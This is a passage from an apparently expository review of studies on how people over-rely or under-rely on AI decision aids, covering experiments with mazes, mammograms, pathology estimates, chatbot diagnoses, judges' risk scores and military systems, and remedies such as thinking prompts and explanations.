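Making the loss ten times larger changes behaviour only where checking is easy. Someone who follows the aid unless a check reveals an error would accept 20% of its wrong advice in the bottom left cell and all of it in the other three. If the loss were $1,000, checking would be worthwhile even where it is hard, but the person would still accept 70% of the wrong advice there. The rule therefore predicts that higher stakes will reduce over-reliance a lot when advice is easy to check and much less when it is hard.

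Task difficulty matters here only if it means that checking an answer takes more effort or is less likely to reveal an error, as when the only way to check is to redo the work.

The rule also assumes that checking does no harm, but an inconclusive check may lead someone to reject good advice. Let *f* be the share of right advice that a person rejects after checking, and suppose that both kinds of mistake cost the same. The net value of a check is then:

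*L* × [*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*] − *c*

For the costly check, the part in square brackets turns negative once *f* exceeds about 3.3%. Someone who rejects 4% of right recommendations would do better not to check, and higher stakes would make their checking more harmful. This could be why people sometimes gain nothing from trying harder on a task they can't do.

### Where the rule breaks down

People act on the error rate they believe in, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks an aid errs 2% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, will not make the $2 check until $125 is at stake. Stakes can also change this belief. In the third film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to AI raised people's confidence in their answers by 10.5 points less when money was at stake than when it was not (p = 0.006). Besides giving them something to lose, the money may have made them doubt the AI's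 answers.

A deadline can rule out a check that would be well worth making. In an emergency, the loss from an error and the value of each minute also tend to rise together. If *L* and *c* both double, the rule gives the same answer.

Habit is a bigger problem, because the rule treats every check as a choice, and people whose attention has drifted aren't choosing anything.

A person's incentive to check the aid's answer depends on how much a mistake would cost that person. If a mistake costs a customer $1,000 but the clerk only $20, the clerk has no selfish reason to make a $2 check that has less than a 10% chance of preventing the mistake. Fear of blame can raise the clerk's own loss, but it can also lead people to avoid the aid, or to follow it because that is easier to defend.

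### Checking an AI's route through a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar account with 731 online workers. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a suggested exit from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

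Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by seeing whether the route crossed one. Others got the route in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. Those with no route had to solve the maze to check the suggestion.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
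|---|---|---|
| Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted route | 340 | Without a route, people over-relied more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The route reduced over-reliance only in hard mazes. |
| Highlighted or written route | 340, including 170 from the row above | People over-relied less with the highlighted route, in both medium and hard mazes. |
| How obvious the route made an error (hard mazes) | 286, including 255 from the rows above | Nobody over-relied when the route turned blue after crossing a wall. |
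| Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer (hard mazes) | 114 | People over-relied less with the larger bonus. |
| How much pay people would give up to see a route | 76 | People gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one. |

The last experiment measured adoption, and the other four measured how people handled advice they had already received. Over-reliance here means choosing the same wrong exit as the AI, which someone guessing at random would do a quarter of the time.

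The effects were large. The paper's estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, in hard mazes, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them with a highlighted route (plausible range 6% to 29%), or about 28% with the larger bonus (19% to 40%).

Written routes did no better than no route, so an explanation seems to help only if it makes checking easier. When it does, difficulty matters less, because a person doesn't have to solve the maze to see that a route crosses a wall.

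The rule for checking also fits the bonus result. The AI was wrong one time in five, so a check certain to reveal an error was worth up to 10 cents when a correct answer earned 50 cents, and up to a fifth of a cent when it earned one cent. At the base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants would earn those amounts in 30 seconds and about half a second. But people must have cared about more than money, because the 15 whose routes turned blue accepted no wrong suggestions even though they earned nothing extra for being right.

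The payment experiment could also have tested the rule's main prediction, because only half of the participants had a highlighted route. The larger bonus should have made more difference to people with the route, who could check the suggestions quickly. But Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the route in separate models and did not report whether one changed the effect of the other. Each person also saw only about two wrong suggestions at each level of pay, so the experiment might have missed such a difference anyway.

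An appendix describes two earlier preregistered studies in which people answered questions about one or five Wikipedia paragraphs with an AI's help. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped both early. They suggest that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one because many participants skimmed for key words. That is plausible, but it means the successful results come from a task the researchers chose after another had failed.

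Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because a route that passes through a wall is certainly wrong. An explanation of a diagnosis or a loan decision rarely contains such clear proof of error. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* also expresses doubt that the cost-benefit account extends to explanations in human-AI work generally. *WebXAII* (2025) rebuilt the maze task, but to demonstrate software for running such experiments rather than to replicate the study.

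### When trying harder doesn't help

Another paper titled *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) poses the most direct challenge. Participants looked at pictures of creatures made of blocks and judged whether each had an invented bone disease, defined as having at least two of a set of symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with AI recommendations, 12 of which were wrong.

In the low-stakes version, the disease was mild, and participants expected a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes version, the disease was life-threatening, and they expected a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone eventually received £4.50. Johnson predicted that higher stakes would reduce over-reliance.

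People in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, but they accepted more of the AI's wrong advice and were no more accurate. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group (p = 0.054).

According to the abstract, participants deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer, but the paper's estimates don't support this. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the combined odds ratio is about 0.99 (3.09 × 0.32), so extra time neither helped nor hurt.

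The experiment is also small, with 52 people in the analysis. Both groups' median rating of the task's importance was the highest possible, so the life-threatening disease may not have felt much more serious than the mild one. Still, the result fits part of the account above. A participant who was still unsure after looking for the symptoms twice had no better test to try, and the rule predicts that higher stakes will make little difference in that situation. But it doesn't predict an increase in over-reliance, which Johnson suggests may come from people passing responsibility to the AI when they feel uncertain and under pressure.

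Results were similar in the hotel-review task. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the revised version of their study, Haduong and Smith paid people $0.50 for each correct answer and, in one condition, also took away $0.80 for each wrong one. People facing the penalty were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, by 6% when the advice came without an explanation and by 8% when it came with one written by ChatGPT. These drops may be due to chance, since pressure did not significantly predict this outcome in the regression. The explanations didn't help people check the advice, because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict.

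Money reduced over-reliance in the mazes and the bat-and-ball problems, where people could prove an answer wrong, but not in the tasks with hotel reviews or block creatures, where they mostly couldn't. The rule predicts this pattern, but the pattern comes from comparing experiments with different tasks, payments and participants.

### Experiments that vary both

Very few experiments vary stakes and difficulty together. One small study came close by varying the cost of an error and the cost of verification while 32 adults did a counting task with an imperfect aid. They relied on the aid less as errors became more costly, as the rule predicts. But according to the abstract, they also relied on it more when verification was cheaper, contrary to the rule. Older participants adjusted less to the changing costs than younger ones, and participants generally relied on the aid too little.

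*Leaving money on the table* and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* examined difficulty together with the aid's reliability, but neither varied the stakes. In the second study, 36 students classified shapes. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) used computer simulations, in which over-reliance rose from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks became harder, and a better AI cut it to 0.16 on the hard tasks. These figures can suggest hypotheses, but simulated users behave according to the researchers' assumptions.

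Mazes would be a good way to test how stakes and difficulty work together. Researchers could use small or large mazes to vary difficulty, highlight the AI's route or leave it unmarked to vary how easy it is to check, and set a low or high penalty for a wrong exit, giving eight combinations. Longer routes take more time to inspect, so they would need to measure checking time for each maze size. Participants should face real losses, some much larger than the possible gain, and should say afterwards how serious the decision felt. The AI should give both right and wrong suggestions.

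To separate adopting from checking, researchers should require some participants to request the suggestion and show it to others automatically. They should also record what participants do before answering. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based hiring, measured time, clicks and pages visited. People who had been warned that the system could make errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. But they spent longer on the detailed view at that level (74 seconds compared with 48) and clicked more often there (22 times compared with 12). Judging only by total time on that level, the warning would seem to have made people less careful.

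Such an experiment would also have to be large. Suppose higher stakes cut acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% when checking is easy, and from 60% to 55% when it is hard. If each person saw one wrong suggestion, researchers would need about 1,350 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two effects. Showing each person several wrong suggestions would reduce that number, but 52 participants would probably still be too few.

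## Do professionals in high-stakes jobs over-rely or under-rely?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online workers, who lost a few pounds at most if they followed bad advice. Radiologists, judges and soldiers have years of training, and their mistakes harm other people. They still over-rely and under-rely on decision aids, and sometimes the same person does both. Researchers who plant wrong advice tend to find over-reliance, while those who study how professionals overrule an aid tend to find under-reliance.

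### Wrong advice about medical scans

Some of the largest effects come from breast-cancer screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

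*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The last two columns of the table cover scans on which the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, AI false alarm |
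|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The most experienced readers of brain scans seemed unaffected by false alarms, although each percentage in those columns comes from only 30 readings. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with wrong advice.

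When the AI suggested the correct rating, the same radiologists still gave a wrong one to about one mammogram in five. This under-reliance was about as common among experienced radiologists as among inexperienced ones.

The mammography figures compare images with right and wrong advice but don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, so they can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, and that the first ten suggestions were correct in order to make it credible. An aid in a hospital should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures can't be applied directly to practice.

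In another mammography study, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also paid less visual attention to these cases. Unlike the simulated flights, this study gives evidence that radiologists missed cancers at least partly because they looked less.

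### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

The largest experiment with radiologists found the opposite error. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose patients from chest X-rays. In some cases, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

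The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their accuracy, so they had a good reason not to defer to the AI completely.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion:

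log-odds with AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds without AI

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both weights should be 1.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is ten times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. Giving full weight to both the radiologist's initial estimate and the prediction would raise the estimate to 71%. With the weights above, it rises only to 35%.

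Giving the AI's prediction full weight would also be a mistake, because the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray. If both have noticed the same shadow, the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists ignored this overlap, which can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and for a particular patient the radiologist estimates a 60% chance and the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is higher than one in ten, a radiologist who ignores the overlap would treat it as evidence of disease and raise the estimate. But if the shadow were a sign of disease, the AI would probably have given a higher figure, so its 30% may be a reason to lower the estimate.

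The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident, often correctly, that a condition was absent. These effects roughly cancelled out. So radiologists can give an AI too little weight overall and still let it mislead them in particular cases.

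This experiment is closer to ordinary work than most. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the patients, which suggests they made a similar effort. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI too little weight in a separate experiment, although they gave it more when they believed it was more accurate.

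Evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolisms (blockages in the arteries of the lungs). Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply after its introduction and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when to trust it or started checking less carefully.

The doctors accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. When they disagreed with it, follow-up scans were more likely to confirm their judgment if they had diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not reported than if they had dismissed one that it had. They therefore seem to have been better at catching emboli the AI missed than at recognising its false alarms, although patients who get a second scan may not be typical.

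### Pathologists against the clock

Before ordering some genetic tests on a tumour, pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a sample are cancerous. If too few are cancerous, the test may miss a mutation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

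The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points without AI to 12 with it. To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% cancerous cells, the minimum for one common type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 judgments with AI (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side with the AI's help.

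The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but experts who followed it across the threshold were wrong more often than right. Both can be true because the second result counts only changes that cross the threshold. A move from 24% to 26% can count as an error, while a large improvement from 90% to 70% isn't counted.

The 7% figure resembles the rates that Goddard and colleagues reported for older clinical software, but it is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, the 38 cases would be 27% of the judgments with wrong advice. But some experts would have crossed the threshold without advice, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so they couldn't subtract these cases.

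The error occurred in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure didn't make it more frequent. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 points without it, but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

There is better evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI in general. Their average reliance, on a measure similar to weight on advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). That isn't necessarily a mistake, because their average error when working alone also rose under time pressure, from 13.6 to 15.3 points.

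A countdown also imperfectly reproduces the time pressure of a busy day. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because of the number of samples waiting, so they can spend longer on a difficult one if they hurry through the others. In practice, fatigue may matter more than the seconds available for a single image.

### Doctors with chatbots

A chatbot can suggest a diagnosis and give reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

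| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the groups did equally well on those, their reasoning scores differed by about 28 points on the other three. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

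The comparison group had correct recommendations for the same cases, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial therefore does not show that the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

An earlier trial suggests that doctors can also get too little from a chatbot. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors on similar cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a chatbot had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. The chatbot working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with access may have under-relied on the chatbot by rejecting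 good answers, or they may have used it poorly by not asking the questions that would have produced good answers.

In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered, saw a chatbot's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the chatbot's reasoning didn't prevent this, even though they tended to rate the biased responses poorly. But this is weak evidence of over-reliance, because a doctor who keeps a right answer after bad advice hasn't relied on the advice. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio between 6 and 5,868.

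### Judges who overrule risk scores

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Judges see the estimate but make the final decision. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so a judge who wrongly detains someone may never find out.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method for evaluating judges' decisions despite this gap. They used records from one American city, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant between 2016 and 2020 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

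This is among the best evidence of under-reliance outside a laboratory, because the decisions and their consequences were real. But the study also found that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, counts 62 judges in the study, so about six were in this group. The less accurate judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would cause trouble. The better judges may have been relying on more useful information, but six people are too few to establish that.

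Judges elsewhere vary in how often they follow algorithms. *Man and machine* cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies that found frequent overrides. Neither result shows whether judges relied on the tools appropriately. A judge may agree with a recommendation because of the facts of the case, and an override may be correct.

Judges' reliance on a tool can also depend on who the defendant is. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. But Virginia's judges also departed from the tool in ways that spared young people the longer sentences it would have produced.

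In the experiments on teachers' contracts described earlier, people relied on the algorithm selectively, in that they were readier to act on a low score if it matched an ethnic stereotype. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither selective reliance nor automation bias. The test took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but they had not tested civil servants before it.

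### Blame and office rules

People may avoid an algorithm because they expect more blame if it fails, but an official recommendation can protect a judge from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions of risk hadn't changed.

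If the prediction stays the same, the recommendation adds little information about how dangerous a defendant is, but it may reduce the blame a judge faces for a mistake. A judge who releases someone against a tool's recommendation has sole responsibility for the decision, while one who follows a recommendation to release can point to the tool if the defendant commits a crime. Albright's results are consistent with this explanation, but judges might also treat the recommendation as a statement of official policy.

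Elections raise the stakes for judges personally. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions did little for public safety.

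This is a rare test of how professionals respond when they have more to lose, and its results don't fit the claim that higher stakes make people warier of algorithms. The judges followed the algorithm more when doing so would protect them. They might have become less willing to follow recommendations for release, since voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about one who stayed in jail unnecessarily.

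An organisation can also keep people following a tool that no longer distinguishes between cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a risk tool for US immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain. Supervisors then overruled more of the officers' decisions to release, which counteracted the increase in overrides.

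The final decisions don't show what each officer believed. An officer may see that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway, because disagreeing takes extra work and a supervisor will probably overrule the officer. This still counts as over-reliance, but teaching the officer about the limits of algorithms wouldn't fix it.

### Military accidents

Two military cases often serve as examples of over-reliance and under-reliance. One involved the Patriot air-defence system in 2003, when failures in its automated tracking and in its ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles contributed to two incidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, so the operators were partly following their organisation's rule when they trusted the system.

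The crew of the USS Vincennes, by contrast, rejected their system's correct identification of an airliner in 1988. Trusting the machine did harm with the Patriot but would have helped on the Vincennes, so a general rule to trust or to distrust it would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

In both accidents, though, people accepted the more threatening interpretation. A crew that expects an attack may believe a machine that reports an enemy and doubt one that reports a civilian, even if it has no general tendency to trust or distrust machines. Two accidents aren't enough to establish this. They also can't be used to estimate how often crews make either error, since cases in which operators correctly trust or overrule a system rarely become famous.

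Workload may become a bigger problem as armies use AI to find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in a US Army corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. A team that small can't give each target as much attention, unless the system removes most of the checking that people used to do.

According to Kahn and colleagues, US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, where it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. If commanders also decide faster, they have less time to notice that the information is wrong or out of date.

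Soldiers don't always defer, however, as the earlier experiments with Israeli personnel and West Point cadets showed.

### How one profession can make both errors

A professional who can't tell an aid's good advice from its bad will sometimes over-rely on it and sometimes under-rely on it, unless they always follow or always reject it. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The table shows what happens if the doctor sides with the AI equally often when it is right and when it is wrong.

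| | Sides with the AI 60% of the time | Sides with the AI 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 32 | 56 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Total errors | 44 | 62 |

The doctor in the first column followed the advice in 60% of the 20 cases where it was wrong, and 32 of the doctor's 40 overrides were mistakes. A researcher who looked only at the cases with wrong advice might diagnose automation bias, and one who looked only at the overrides might diagnose algorithm aversion, although both would be describing the same habit. This is one reason experiments with planted errors and studies of judges' overrides can reach such different conclusions about professionals.

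Scepticism alone is a poor remedy, as the second column shows. The doctor accepts half as much wrong advice but makes 18 more errors overall. Experience can have the same drawback if it only makes people more attached to their own judgment. In the pathology experiment, the most experienced experts gave the AI's estimates about 0.18 less weight than the least experienced did, on a scale from 0 to 1. That protects them from the AI's errors, but they also benefit less when it is right.

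The mammography results are more encouraging. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the least experienced and did slightly better when the advice was right, so they must have been able to tell right advice from wrong to some extent. They could check the advice because they knew how to read the image themselves.

But expertise doesn't guarantee this. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their chest X-ray data in which neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from using it. In another analysis, radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically benefited more. A radiologist who knows which conditions they often miss has a reason to rely on the AI for those and to trust their own reading of the rest.

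## Can a remedy reduce both errors at once?

To reduce both errors, a remedy has to help people tell right advice from wrong. A warning that an aid makes mistakes gives people a reason to doubt even its correct advice, while praise for its record gives them a reason to accept even its wrong advice, so either message may reduce one error only by increasing the other.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates this ability from a general readiness to accept advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where an AI contradicts a person's first answer. They compare the share of right advice that people accept with the share of wrong advice that they accept:

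d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. The table shows three invented users who each disagree with an aid on 100 yes-or-no questions.

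| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Errors if the aid is right 80 times | Errors if the aid is right 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 20 | 35 |
| Ben | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 30 | 30 |
| Cara | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 14 | 20 |

Ada and Ben are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but Ada is more willing to accept advice. A warning could make Ada behave like Ben, and a reassuring message could make Ben behave like Ada, without teaching either of them which advice to doubt. Cara is better than both at telling right advice from wrong, and she makes the fewest errors in both columns.

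Reducing one error can be worthwhile even if it increases the other. If both errors do equal harm, Ada does better than Ben whenever the aid is right in more than 60% of the cases where it disagrees with them. When the aid is right in 80 of 100 such cases, Ada accepts six more pieces of wrong advice than Ben but rejects 16 fewer pieces of right advice. Ben would then do better only if accepting wrong advice did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

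Real users are much worse than these invented ones at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with about 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted their first answer, people accepted 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, a d′ of only about 0.4. They were also reluctant to change their minds. In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted people rightly about 21 times and wrongly about 13 times. By those averages, people got 16 or 17 of these 34 disagreements wrong, and would have got 13 wrong if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

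The right remedy depends on the task. In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people working alone were 51% accurate, so persuading them to accept more advice would have been enough. In another, on whether book reviews were positive, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. They already accepted advice about as readily as they should, and only becoming much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice would have helped.

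### Prompts to think

One way to improve discrimination is to make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this approach to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three prompts on online workers and analyzed data from 199 of them. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three prompts did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. The row for right advice is an estimate from the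 paper's averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The prompts cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people who saw them still did much worse on those pictures than people with no AI. They also seem to have used correct advice slightly less. By these estimates, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the prompts did more than make people warier of all advice. Some participants would have given the same answers without the AI, so these values can be compared with each other but not with those from the ten datasets.

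Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right on three quarters of the pictures. The gain of 19 points on the quarter it got wrong was roughly cancelled by the loss of 5 points on the rest. If both effects stayed the same size, the prompts would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79% of the time.

Participants rated the systems with prompts as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for any company that wants customers to keep using its product. In those cases, prompts raised the share who found the right ingredient by 21 points among people who enjoy thinking hard, only slightly more than the 17 points among the rest, although Buçinca and colleagues suggest that prompts mainly benefit the first group. The stakes were low, with a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch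 of participants.

In a later experiment with harder tasks, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and count the beans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered first, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers compared ordinary advice with advice that carried a disclaimer urging caution, advice with its uncertain words highlighted, and hints that left people to work out the answer.

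These changes generally reduced over-reliance, but they also reduced useful reliance. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. This may be because people who doubted the advice could reread the argument, but couldn't count beans hidden inside a jar. The hints helped people keep their own right answers on both tasks, but took significantly longer to process. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 20% of their pay, so this experiment tested difficulty but not high stakes.

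The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. Answering first makes people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but they may also defend their own answer when the AI is right.

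### Explanations

An explanation could show users that an AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) imagine a military analyst whose software identifies an enemy vehicle. The explanation shows that the software focused on the camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints different vehicles in the same patterns, so they doubt the identification.

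An explanation helps users catch bad advice only if they know something that exposes the flaw. Otherwise, it may make the advice more persuasive. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and co-authors with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations, but they were no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone.

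Berger and colleagues also examined 16 versions of AI advice with explanations, covering about 50,000 decisions. They found no clear pattern in either discrimination or readiness to accept advice. In one dataset, explanations did not improve dermatologists' accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, make the stronger claim that explanations can lead people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the verdict. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

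A simple comparison of the two groups does not establish the claim. The correlations in the paper imply that people given explanations made about 1.1 harmful switches each, compared with about 0.8 for people without them. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). Both groups made about 0.6 helpful switches each.

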